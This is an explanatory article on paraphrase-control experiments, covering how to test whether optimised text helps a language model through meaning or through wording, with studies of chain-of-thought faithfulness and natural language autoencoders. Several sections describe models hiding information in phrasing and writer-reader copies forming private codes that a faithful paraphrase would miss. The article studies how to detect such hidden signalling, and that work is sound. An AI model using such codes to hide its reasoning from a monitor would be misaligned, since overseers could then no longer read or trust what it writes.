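# Choosing paraphrasers and checking that meaning is preserved in paraphrase-control experiments

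## What a paraphrase control is

A paraphrase control tests whether a text helps a language model through its content or its wording. The experimenter rewords the text without changing its meaning, gives the new version to the same model on the same task, and measures how much of the benefit remains. Researchers use paraphrase controls on prompts, explanations, summaries, and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer.

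"Paraphrase" has its everyday sense here. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes paraphrasing as conveying the same meaning with different expressions. In its example, a researcher who has to write a paper a second time would phrase it differently, but the content would stay "pretty consistent". Two wordings seldom have exactly the same meaning, so an experimenter has to decide how close the meanings must be.

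### Writers, readers and quirks

Such a test is needed when one model writes text for another and the second model's task score shapes what the first one writes. The first is the writer model, and the second, whose score the experimenter measures, is the reader model.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter writer model a maths or coding problem with its solution, and trained it to explain how the two connect. The writer's reward rose with the probability that a second small model, the student, assigned to the correct solution after reading the explanation. This reward alone cannot distinguish an explanation that teaches from wording that happens to raise that probability. The paper identifies the extreme case, an explanation that simply repeats the solution, and adds a penalty for steps that the student would find improbable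 given only the question and the previous steps. The penalty deals with repetition, but it is less clear that it deals with wording that suits this one student, since it relies on the same student's probabilities. The explanations also improved a 32-billion-parameter student, so at least part of their value was not specific to the small one.

An optimised text is one that someone has shaped to raise a reader model's score, either by training the writer or by generating many candidates and keeping the best. A plain text covers the same subject without any tuning to the reader, and serves as the baseline. Surface form is a text's wording, sentence order, layout and length, as opposed to its meaning. A quirk is a feature of surface form that raises one reader model's score without adding meaning that other readers could use. For example, a reader might answer more accurately whenever a text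 opens with a particular stock phrase, and a writer given enough training to raise that reader's score would learn to open with it.

A text's score can improve while the text itself gets worse. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model together. The writer copy turned a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the reader copy tried to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training did not require the description to make sense to anyone else. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The team then started both copies' training with ordinary written summaries and penalised drift. They did not see the collapse again, though they think enough further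 training would probably bring it back.

A quirk in fluent prose is harder to notice than garbled text. One way to look for it is to give the same text to other models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used automatic search to find better prompts for solving chess puzzles, then tried the best prompts on other models. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Another prompt, found for a different model, raised the scores of all seven. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran a similar test with eleven models on a reasoning task and found an average change of −1.4% when a prompt was used on a model other than its own.

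These transfer tests show that optimised text can suit one reader, but not why. A prompt that warns against a mistake only one model makes will help only that model, and the warning is content that would survive any faithful rewording. *Surrogate Fidelity* offers a similar explanation, that a prompt fitted to one model's failures does not generally repair another's. A paraphrase control instead keeps the reader fixed and changes the wording.

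### The experiment in order

1. Score the reader model on the task after it has read the plain text.
2. Score it again, on the same questions and with the same settings, after it has read the optimised text. The difference between the two scores is the gain that needs explaining.
3. Have a paraphraser rewrite the optimised text. The paraphraser can be a person, a set of rules or another model.
4. Check that the rewrite has new wording and the old meaning. This comes before any scoring, because an experimenter who already knows the score may be tempted to find fault with the paraphrases that gave an awkward result.
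5. Score the reader on the paraphrase.
6. Compare the three scores.

The comparison fits into one number, the retained share, which is the part of the gain that is still there after paraphrasing:

retained share = (paraphrase score − plain score) / (optimised score − plain score)

In an invented example, a reader model answers 60% of exam questions correctly after reading an ordinary study guide, 80% after reading a guide that a writer model has optimised for that reader, and 72% after reading a paraphrase of the optimised guide. The optimised guide gained 20 points over the ordinary one and the paraphrase gained 12, so the retained share is 12/20, or 0.6. Paraphrasing removed the other 8 points.

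A retained share of 1 means that the paraphrase worked as well as the original, and 0 means that it worked no better than plain text. The share exceeds 1 if the paraphrase beats the original, and it is negative if the paraphrase does worse than plain text, which is usually a reason to doubt the paraphrase. It is undefined when the optimised text brought no gain, and nearly useless when the gain was small. With a gain of 2 points, a chance error of 1 point in the paraphrase score changes the retained share by 0.5. It is therefore better to report the three scores alongside the retained share.

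The choice of baseline also changes the result. Many experiments compare a text with no text. For example, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, studied skills, which are written procedures that AI agents consult while they work. They ran each problem with no skill, with the correct skill, with a paraphrase of it, and with variants that changed the skill's name or content. The no-skill baseline suits their question, which is whether the skill changes the answer at all, but it is weak for detecting quirks. Suppose the reader in the invented example scores 40% with no study guide. Measured from that score, the optimised guide gained 40 points and its paraphrase 32, so the retained share rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although the wording has not changed. The gain now includes the benefit of ordinary subject matter, which any guide would have supplied, and this makes the quirk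 look smaller.

### Two conditions that pull against each other

The retained share means what it seems to mean only if the rewrite changed the wording and kept the meaning. Failure on either side leaves a characteristic error. If the paraphraser changes too little, the quirk may pass into the paraphrase untouched and the retained share comes out near 1, which clears a text that deserved suspicion. If the paraphraser loses a fact that the reader needed, the score falls and the experimenter sees what looks like a quirk. (A drop can have other causes too, such as a clumsier style.)

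Meeting both conditions is hard because any change of wording can change the meaning. For example, a laboratory guide might say "Add the acid slowly to the water." The paraphrase "Pour the acid gradually into the water" keeps the meaning, but it is so close to the original that a quirk in the sentence's structure would survive. "Combine the acid and the water gradually" changes the structure more but loses the order of mixing, which was the point of the instruction. Numbers, names, formulas and technical terms are even harder to paraphrase because they often have no substitute, and when they don't, no faithful paraphrase can remove a quirk that lies in them.

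Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show why the second condition matters. They rewrote their finished descriptions in several ways and measured how well the reader copy could still rebuild the numbers. Reconstruction got only slightly worse after paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points or translating into French. It got considerably worse when the description was summarised in two or three sentences, or rewritten for coherence with contradictory claims removed. Both of these rewrites remove information by design, so the team did not count the larger drops as evidence of a hidden code. If the summary had been labelled a paraphrase, its drop would have looked like such evidence.

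The first condition covers more than vocabulary. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the written skills for 82 agent tasks and presented the same knowledge in two layouts, one a single long file and the other a short file with pointers to supporting documents. The second layout produced 17 more successes in 410 matched trials, and agents opened an average of 3.85 separate resources per run, compared with 1.18 for the first. To support the claim that only the layout differed, the team ran automatic checks on the files, used an automated audit to compare task scope, constraints and output requirements, and sent doubtful cases to human review. A paraphraser who replaces every word but keeps the headings, order and length therefore leaves unchanged a part of surface form that can change behaviour. A layout effect may not count as a quirk, though, because a well-arranged document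 may help every reader.

Published experiments differ widely in how much evidence they give that the two conditions hold. *GhazalBench* (2026), a test of how well models recall lines of Persian and English verse, measures both conditions and reports scores of 0.906 out of 1 for similarity of meaning and about 2 out of 100 for word overlap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an inspection of ten paraphrased pieces of reasoning, which generally kept their meaning. The sample is small, and the inspection took place after the experiment, to explain an unstable result.

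### An early use: reasoning before an answer

The design drew attention in 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. One worry was that a model might store useful information in its punctuation or word choice, where a human reader would miss it. They suggested that training could encourage this if it rewarded correct answers while discouraging length, or if it gave the model a reason to disguise what it was doing.

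The same model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, wrote and read the chains of thought. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, ranging from school science to algebra and logic, and the team sampled 100 chains for each question. A language model then paraphrased the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Its instruction asked for a text "conveying exactly the same information but using different wording", which covers both conditions of validity. The paraphraser was not given the question, which made it less likely to add reasoning that would lead to the right answer. It was apparently the same 175-billion-parameter model, since the paper mentions a different model only for another experiment.

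After each partial rewrite, the original model continued the reasoning from where the paraphrase stopped and then chose its answer. Lanham and colleagues used this method because the last sentences of a chain nearly always state the answer, so a paraphrase of the whole chain would give the model the answer. However, the model wrote the remainder in its own phrasing, so any hidden code could have re-formed there. The team also counted how often the model reached the same answer as it had with the original chain, which gives some evidence on whether this happened. If the phrasing carried a message, rewriting more of the chain should have destroyed more of it, and agreement should have stayed flat or fallen. Agreement instead rose smoothly on most tasks, with slight exceptions on the algebra and logic sets for chains of six sentences.

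Accuracy with paraphrased reasoning stayed close to accuracy with the original on almost every task, however much of the chain the paraphraser had rewritten. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to be what made the reasoning useful. They also warned that they could not independently observe the model's internal process, and that each of their tests could rule out at most one kind of failure.

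The conclusion is reasonable for that model, but the evidence is weaker than eight tasks suggest. Compared with answering at once, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on the algebra set. It added at most 4.4 points on the other seven tasks, and lowered accuracy on one of them. Where reasoning adds less than a point, a paraphrase has almost no gain to remove, so most of the evidence comes from the algebra questions. The paper also doesn't report how often the paraphrases kept their meaning, and of its two printed examples, one changes too little and the other loses meaning. The first only changes "1x2x3" to "1 times 2 times 3", which would leave most quirks of wording intact. In the second, the original ends by naming choice (C) as the answer, but the paraphrase ends with a general remark about light and sound and names no choice.

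Later experiments have added comparisons that the 2023 study lacked. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), language models read records of an agent's work and had to find the step where it went wrong. A paraphraser rewrote the reasoning at the faulty step and, in a separate condition, at the step before it. The second condition tested the effect of rewriting text that should not matter. GPT-4.1 found 174 of 285 errors in the original records, 178 after the faulty step was rewritten and 169 after the step before it was rewritten. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 167, 168 and 166. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4.1's small improvement ran from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so its performance could still depend modestly on wording.

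## What a drop in score shows, and what no drop shows

The same result in a paraphrase control can have several causes. Besides the lost facts and surviving quirks already described, an unfamiliar style can lower the score, and random error can hide a real drop.

| Result | Possible explanation | Example in a study guide | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drops | The paraphrase removed a quirk | A stock phrase that helps this reader has gone | A second reader loses little or nothing |
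| Score drops | The paraphrase lost information | The exception to a rule has gone | A second reader loses about as much, and a meaning check finds the gap |
| Score drops | The new style distracts the reader | Short notes have become long formal paragraphs | A plain text loses as much when the same paraphraser rewrites it |
| No drop | Meaning carries the gain | The guide explains a method that the plain guide left out | Deleting the explanation lowers the score |
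| No drop | The quirk survived | The stock phrase is still there | A heavier rewrite lowers the score with the meaning intact |
| No drop | The test was too noisy | Chance errors of 5 points hide a real loss of 4 | The uncertainty interval includes losses that would matter |

These explanations can also combine. If a paraphraser removes a quirk that had raised the score by five points, but also untangles confusing sentences that had lowered it by five, the score won't change.

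Distraction is easy to overlook as a cause of a lower score, because a faithful paraphrase seems to give the model everything it had before. Fabien Roger ran into this problem in exploratory experiments on paraphrasing, which he has studied as a way to strip hidden messages out of models' reasoning. He wanted to paraphrase each paragraph as the model produced it, so he had to divide the reasoning into pieces. Asking the model to put its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing at all, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. The finding is informal, and Roger thought there might be a less distracting way to divide the text. But an experimenter who compared paraphrased blocks with ordinary reasoning would have attributed the drop caused by the blocks to paraphrasing, and might have taken it for a sign of hidden messages.

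### Comparison arms

An experimenter can separate these explanations by adding arms, which are further conditions run with the same questions and settings.

The most useful extra arm is a paraphrase of the plain text. Nobody shaped the plain text to suit the reader, so it should have few quirks to lose. Any drop in its score therefore shows the general harm done by that paraphraser, including dropped facts, clumsy sentences and any trouble the reader has with the paraphraser's style. This comparison requires giving the paraphraser the same instructions for both texts, with no indication of which one is optimised.

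A layout-only arm keeps every word and changes the headings, bullets or line breaks. Roger's marked blocks were in effect an arm of this kind. If changing the layout alone lowers the score as much as the full paraphrase does, the choice of words probably had little to do with the drop.

Shuffling the bullet points of a list usually preserves its meaning, as long as no point depends on an earlier one, so an experimenter can use it to test for a quirk in the order. Shuffling the words within a sentence can change its meaning, for example by turning "the acid goes into the water" into "the water goes into the acid". A drop in score after word shuffling may therefore come from lost meaning or from a lost quirk.

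Translation replaces nearly all the vocabulary and much of the grammar, so it is a strong test for quirks that lie in particular English words. It leaves names, numbers, layout and the order of points mostly intact. Translation can also lower the score simply because the reader is weaker in the new language, and translating the plain text as well would help to measure that effect.

A second reader is a model that had no part in shaping the text. If the paraphraser lost a fact, both readers' scores should drop. If it removed a quirk that only the first reader could use, most of the drop should be in the first reader's score. The comparison works best when the second reader is about as capable as the first but otherwise has little in common with it, since a closely related model may be able to use the same quirk.

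When paraphrasing doesn't lower the score, it also helps to delete the key facts or replace them with false ones, and check that the score then falls. If it doesn't, the reader was not using those facts on this task, and a steady score after paraphrasing is little reason to attribute the gain to them.

### Subtracting the general cost

In the invented example, the reader scored 60% with the plain guide, 80% with the optimised guide and 72% with a paraphrase of the optimised guide. Suppose the same paraphraser rewrites the plain guide, and the score falls from 60% to 57%.

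| | Original | Paraphrase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised guide | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Plain guide | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Gain of optimised over plain | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Paraphrasing cost the plain guide 3 points, although it had no special wording to lose. If the optimised guide paid the same general cost, then 3 of its 8 lost points have nothing to do with a quirk:

loss specific to the optimised wording = (80 − 72) − (60 − 57) = 5 points

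Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. It attributes 5 of the 20 points gained to the optimised wording, instead of the 8 from the simple comparison. The retained share rises from 0.6 to 15/20, or 0.75, because the baseline for the paraphrased optimised guide is now the paraphrased plain guide.

This answer assumes that the general loss from paraphrasing is the same number of points for both guides, which is open to doubt because a guide with more useful content has more to lose. In the same example, the reader scored 40% with no guide, so the plain guide added 20 points and its paraphrase lost 3 of them, or 15%. The optimised guide added 40 points. If paraphrasing removes 15% of whatever a guide adds, the general loss for the optimised guide is 6 points, and only 2 of the 8 lost points are specific to its wording.

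The 5-point estimate can also be too low. A plain guide may be vague where the optimised guide is precise, and a paraphraser will tend to misread vague sentences. The general loss from paraphrasing would then be smaller for the optimised guide, and the quirk would account for more than 5 points of its drop.

The best way to test the assumption is to paraphrase other texts that nobody tuned to this reader, including some that help it about as much as the optimised text does. For example, an experienced teacher might write a guide that raises the reader's score to 79% without seeing the reader's answers. If the score falls by about 3 points when that guide is paraphrased, the assumption looks safe. If it falls by 6, good guides lose more than mediocre ones regardless of who writes them, and the estimate of 2 points is closer to the truth. It also helps to check that the paraphraser changed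 a similar share of the words in each text and lost a similar number of facts.

Testing a second reader on all four texts gives another check. Its specific loss should be near zero, since nobody optimised the guide for it. If it also loses 5 points more on the optimised guide than on the plain one, the loss is probably not peculiar to the first reader. These corrections reduce precision, because the specific loss combines four scores, each with its own chance error, and so is noisier than any one of them.

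### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers have tried most of these arms on natural language autoencoders, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation, the list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one point in a text, and the code is a description in English.

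As described earlier, one copy of the model writes the description and another rebuilds the activation from it. The training error is the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. Each step of training adjusts the reader copy to reduce the error, and rewards the writer copy for descriptions that led to a small one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

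fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A system that ignored the description and always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed the activation perfectly would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on ordinary summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of joint training. A private code between the two copies could have produced part of that rise.

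The main evidence against a code is that paraphrasing, reordering the bullet points and translating into French each lowered the score only slightly. These changes disturb different parts of the surface form, so a code would have to survive all of them to go undetected. The team also repeated the test at several stages of training, which works much like paraphrasing a plain text. Early in training, the writer copy had mostly learned to produce ordinary summaries, so the drop from paraphrasing its descriptions shows roughly how much paraphrasing lowers the score in general. If a code had developed later, the drop should have grown. It did not, which is stronger evidence against a code than the small drop alone.

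The two rewrites that remove information, the summary and the coherence rewrite, are harder to interpret because the drop in score they caused may have grown late in training. This could happen if the descriptions came to hold more information for a short summary to leave out, or if a code developed that only heavy rewriting could break. A second reader could help distinguish these explanations, because its score should fall when information is missing but not when a code is broken.

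### What later audits add

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applied a wider set of changes to a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The score in this audit measures how closely the rebuilt activation's direction matches the original's. Dingeto rescaled it so that 0 is the level reached with mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of score kept |
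|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Hiding the content words removed nearly the whole score, so the measure can detect damage to the text. Paraphrasing preserved 89% of the score, which is therefore good evidence that the reader copy works mainly from the meaning. The comparison does not explain the 11% loss.

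Dingeto's other measurements allow a rough answer. One control replaced the description with the passage that the original model had been reading. The reader copy scored 0.27 with the passage and 0.24 with a paraphrase of it. The passage can serve as a plain text because it covers the same subject and nobody tuned it to the reader copy. Paraphrasing lowered the description's score by 0.09 and the passage's by 0.03. The difference of 0.06 is about a tenth of the description's 0.57 advantage over the passage. As a proportion, however, each text lost about 11% of its score, which leaves no loss to attribute to special wording. These figures don't show which of the two assumptions is right, but the effect of wording is small under either. The passage is an imperfect baseline because the reader copy had trained on descriptions and not on raw text, which Dingeto thinks explains part of the gap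 between the passage's 0.27 and the description's 0.84.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with descriptions of 60 conversations, again using a released autoencoder for a Qwen2.5-7B model. Denamganaï measured how far the rebuilt activation moved after a rewrite, as a fraction of how far it would move if the description were replaced with that of a different conversation. Before running the test, Denamganaï predicted that paraphrasing would do substantial damage. The median paraphrase moved the activation by 0.021 of that distance. Shuffling the words moved it by 0.152, about seven times as far.

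Denamganaï concludes from the shuffling result that any convention shared by the two copies concerns word order, not word choice. This is doubtful, because shuffling also removes much of the text's meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by reordering whole bullet points, and found only a small drop in score.

Another arm of Denamganaï's experiment varied who chose the new words while holding the amount of wording change constant. The outside paraphraser's versions lowered the score more than versions in which the writer copy had chosen the substitute words, even though the writer copy's substitutes did not have to preserve the meaning. The difference was 0.073, with an uncertainty of 0.034. This suggests that the reader copy has some preference for its partner's vocabulary. The preference may be stronger than this difference indicates, because the paraphraser came from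 the same family of models as the writer copy and may have kept some of its typical wording.

The median was low, but about 5% of the paraphrases moved the activation by more than 0.25 of the distance to another conversation's description, even though a language model judge had passed them as equivalent. Denamganaï could not tell from reading the texts which ones these would be. They may contain quirks, or changes of meaning that the judge missed. An experimenter who reports only an average would miss these cases.

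### A code that paraphrasing would miss

In a separate experiment, Dingeto found private codes of a kind that a paraphrase control is poorly suited to detecting. The experiment used small models trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story was a template with slots filled in for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so Dingeto knew every fact in advance. After training a writer copy and a reader copy on a model's activations, Dingeto changed one detail of a description at a time and checked whether the rebuilt activation got worse.

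In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false detail made the rebuilt activation worse. The two copies apparently used "market" and "mirror" as signals for something else in the activation. Codes like this appeared in all five runs of standard training.

A faithful paraphraser would keep the market and the mirror because they are part of the description's meaning. It might write that Mia "carries a looking glass", which could break the code if the reader copy depended on the exact word, but it would not move her back to the forest. A good paraphrase might therefore not lower the score, even though the details are false and would mislead another reader.

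Dingeto detected the code by training a second, independent reader without showing it anything the original pair had written. Between 53% and 89% of the coded details affected the rebuilt activation with the original reader copy, compared with only 8% to 23% with the independent reader. True details still affected what the independent reader rebuilt, so it was not simply worse at the task. Dingeto then trained another independent reader on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of details, and found nearly the same result. The experiment shows that such codes can arise, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the stories use a tiny vocabulary and the models are far smaller than those in practical use.

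### Meaning, truth and usefulness

If a text raises the score as much after a thorough rewording as before, and the experiment was precise enough to detect a loss, the gain probably comes from the text's meaning. This does not show that the text is true, because an accurate paraphrase of a false sentence is also false.

In Denamganaï's experiment, the reader copy was more sensitive to a harmless change of words than to a false claim. One description correctly stated that a user was asking about trademark compliance. Replacing "trademark" with "copyright" made the statement false and changed nothing else. Falsifying one claim in this way increased the error of the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases, which kept every claim true, increased it by 1.78 degrees.

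Denamganaï also tested how often the true description led to a better reconstruction than a false alternative. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Compared with versions of itself containing a single false claim, it did so 60.2% of the time, but the uncertainty interval included the 50% expected from guessing. The meaning that survived paraphrasing was evidently enough to tell one conversation from another, but much less reliable on individual facts. Dingeto's audit had a consistent result. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released autoencoder with false ones, and only about 2% of the claims had a detectable effect on the score. This is a minimum, because the test is not very sensitive.

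In another 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained two autoencoders. The first started, as usual, from descriptions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, guessed what Qwen might be attending to in a passage. For the second, they asked Claude to make every statement false. After this initial training, the autoencoder that started from false descriptions explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for the ordinary one. Joint training almost closed the gap, bringing them to 68% and 70%.

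The descriptions remained mostly false. The researchers had a language model judge the claims about 1,000 new passages. For the system that started from false descriptions, it rated 0.7% of the claims as plausible. For the ordinary system, the rate was 7.6%, down from 21% before joint training. By this measure, joint training improved the rebuilding but made the ordinary system's descriptions less accurate. These systems were small and trained on a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, and the best autoencoders produce true claims far more often. Still, the result shows that a system can rebuild activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely wrong.

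The researchers offered two explanations. The descriptions may contain just enough truth for the reader copy to succeed, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which discusses that last word, explained 67% of the variance. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reader copy can learn, much as "market" came to stand for something else in Dingeto's stories. A paraphrase control would not clearly distinguish these explanations, because a faithful paraphrase would keep both the quoted word and the false statements.

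Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as an inaccurate nickname can pick out the right person. Successfully rebuilding the activation therefore shows that the sentence contains enough information, but is little evidence that the description is accurate.

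Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene in the model. In their example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had not represented Texas, the replacement would probably not have worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits throughout a description, used the reader copy to turn the edit into numbers, and added those numbers to the model's activation. The model switched its rhyme about half the time. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme in a way that no paraphrase could. Šekrst and Geld would still question whether such a result reveals a plan or belief,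 or only some state that influences the answer.

Usefulness to people also needs separate evidence. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training while the loss from paraphrasing stayed small, so descriptions can become harder to read without becoming more dependent on their exact wording. The team tested usefulness directly by asking AI agents to investigate a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. Agents with access to the autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, and did so more often than agents without the autoencoder. This is good evidence that the descriptions help an automated investigator, but the experiment did not measure how much they help human readers.

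## Human, rule-based and model-written paraphrases

Experimenters can ask people to write paraphrases, generate them with fixed rules, translate the text into another language and back, or use a language model. Each method changes only some features of a text, so the choice of paraphraser determines which quirks experimenters can detect with the control.

### Paraphrase types

Paraphrase types are categories of change. The table shows four of them applied to an invented instruction: "Do not open the valve until the pressure falls below 2 bar. The seal can burst."

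| Type | Paraphrase | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Do not open the valve until the pressure drops under 2 bar. The seal can rupture." | Sentence structure and order |
| Syntax | "Until the pressure falls below 2 bar, do not open the valve. The seal can burst." | Every word, and the order of the two points |
| Order | "The seal can burst. Do not open the valve until the pressure falls below 2 bar." | Every word and both sentences |
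| Discourse (how sentences connect) | "Do not open the valve until the pressure falls below 2 bar, because the seal can burst." | Nearly every word, and the order |

A paraphraser that makes only one type of change leaves the effects of other changes untested. Suppose a reader model scores higher when each warning comes after its instruction. A program that only swaps synonyms would keep that order in every paraphrase, so the score would stay the same and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on how the text is written.

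*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured the types separately. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each rewrite followed one of five instructions: change the prepositions, substitute synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, make the style formal, or use African American English. For comparison, the same two models also paraphrased freely. Nine other models then answered the questions.

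Averages over the five types hid opposite effects. On BBQ, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12% on average relative to the original wording, but it rose by 1.92% with formal paraphrases and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. On MMLU, Falcon-7B-Instruct gained about 6% with synonyms, compared with 2.06% on average. Free paraphrasing could not show such differences because the types it contained were unknown.

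Some single subjects showed much larger effects, such as a drop of nearly 12% for Gemma 3 12B in abstract algebra after voice changes. That drop is hard to interpret because single subjects have fewer questions and part of it could come from faulty paraphrases. Both paraphrasers were bad at changing the voice, and often added synonyms or deleted relevant content. On a set of paraphrases that people had checked, only 43% of the voice changes that passed the team's automatic filter met the human standard.

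None of the five instructions asked for a new order of points or a new layout, so an experimenter who suspects a quirk in either would have to add instructions to vary it.

### How the methods compare

The table gives typical strengths and weaknesses. Individual writers and models vary a good deal.

| Method | Fidelity | Variety | Change of wording | Length | Cost | Independence from the reader |
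|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | High within their subject | Moderate | Any type, on request | Easy to control | Highest | High |
| Crowd workers | Uneven, weak on technical detail | High across many workers | Often light without an incentive | Often short | Moderate | High, unless they use a model |
| Synonym and syntax rules | Weak for synonyms, better for simple syntax | Low | One type at a time | Close to the original | Almost nothing | Highest |
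| Translation and back | Fairly high, but fine distinctions can vanish | Low for each language | Words and local syntax | Close to the original | Low | Depends on the translator |
| Models trained to paraphrase | Depends on the training pairs | Adjustable in some models | Mostly within sentences | Close to the original | Low after training | Depends on the base model |
| Prompted general models | High on short texts, less certain on long ones | Many words, but a narrow style | Any type, though not reliably | Can lengthen sentences and compress documents | Low | Depends on the model |

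**Expert writers.** An expert can work out what a whole text means and rewrite it in a new order. The main danger is that experts may use their own knowledge to correct a mistake in a study guide without thinking, or to supply a missing step. Either change gives the reader model information that the original lacked, which may raise the paraphrase's score. Experts therefore need an instruction to keep errors and gaps as they are and report them separately.

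**Crowd workers** do short tasks online for small payments. They usually see one sentence at a time, so they rarely reorder sentences or change how they connect. They may also simplify what they don't understand. Someone who doesn't know that 2 bar matters might naturally write "Wait until the pressure is low before opening the valve", which leaves out the figure.

Rule-based paraphrasers include synonym programs, which replace some of the words in a text with synonyms from a dictionary, and syntax programs, which identify the grammatical parts of a sentence and rearrange them. Both give the same output every time, and the experimenter can list exactly what changed. Both make mistakes because they ignore context. In an example from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money,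 but not in one about a boat tied up on the bank.

**Back-translation** means translating the text into a second language and then back into English. The experimenter chooses the language and the translator, and a language less like English usually forces more changes. Distinctions that the second language doesn't mark can disappear. For example, Spanish "su muestra" can mean his, her, its or their sample, so the translator has to guess on the way back.

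Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how back-translation changes accuracy on ordinary test questions. They translated several English tests into Spanish and back, then gave both versions to English models of three sizes. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, accuracy fell by 1.5, 2.4 and 3.7 points, with the largest fall in the largest model. On easy school science questions it fell by at most 1.3 points, and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it rose slightly. Nobody had optimised these questions for the models, so if an optimised text lost 3 points in back-translation, that would not be suspicious without a plain text for comparison.

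Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, made paraphrases by translating from a formal language instead of a foreign one. They tested models on turning mathematical statements in English into code that a proof-checking program accepts. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each translated the correct formal statements into new English versions, and both models then attempted the task with the original English and with each new set. On a benchmark for the proof checker Isabelle, 12.3% of GPT-4o-mini's first attempts compiled with the original English, 20.9% with its own versions and 13.9% with Claude's. With ten attempts at each problem, Claude succeeded on 57.8% of the originals, 53.3% of GPT-4o-mini's versions and 70.9% of its own.

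The score clearly depended on who wrote the English, but wording may not be the reason. Both writers had seen the formal statement, which is the answer to the task, and could have carried its structure into their English. The new versions were also only loosely similar to the originals, scoring about 62% to 78% on an automatic similarity measure. It is safer to give a paraphraser only the text to rewrite, as Lanham and colleagues did when they withheld the question.

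**Models trained to paraphrase** learn from pairs of texts with the same meaning. A model trained mostly on pairs of sentences gets little practice at reorganising a page, and one trained mostly on near copies tends to change very little. Training on labelled paraphrase types gives more control, but each new type needs more training, so Chataigner and colleagues preferred to prompt general models.

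A paraphraser can also improve a text. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, models trained on paraphrase types reworded instructions for other tasks, and results improved by an average of 6.4% in title writing and 6.3% in summarising. In a paraphrase control, an improvement like this could hide the loss of a quirk.

With a **prompted general model**, the experimenter writes an instruction and sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Chataigner and colleagues used a temperature of 0 so that others could reproduce the output, Janeiro and colleagues used 0.3, and the ChatGPT study described below used 1. A low temperature suits an experiment that needs one stable paraphrase. Generating several paraphrases of the same text requires either a higher temperature or different instructions, because otherwise they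 may be nearly identical.

Models given the same task can keep very different amounts of the original wording. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared rephrasings by LLaMA, which writes one word after another, and LLaDA, which refines a whole passage over several steps. LLaDA's versions overlapped much more with the source. LLaMA's were far more predictable than the human originals, and both models made sentence lengths more even. Evening out sentence lengths removes any quirk that lies in irregular rhythm, but it also gives every paraphrase a smoother style that may itself affect the reader.

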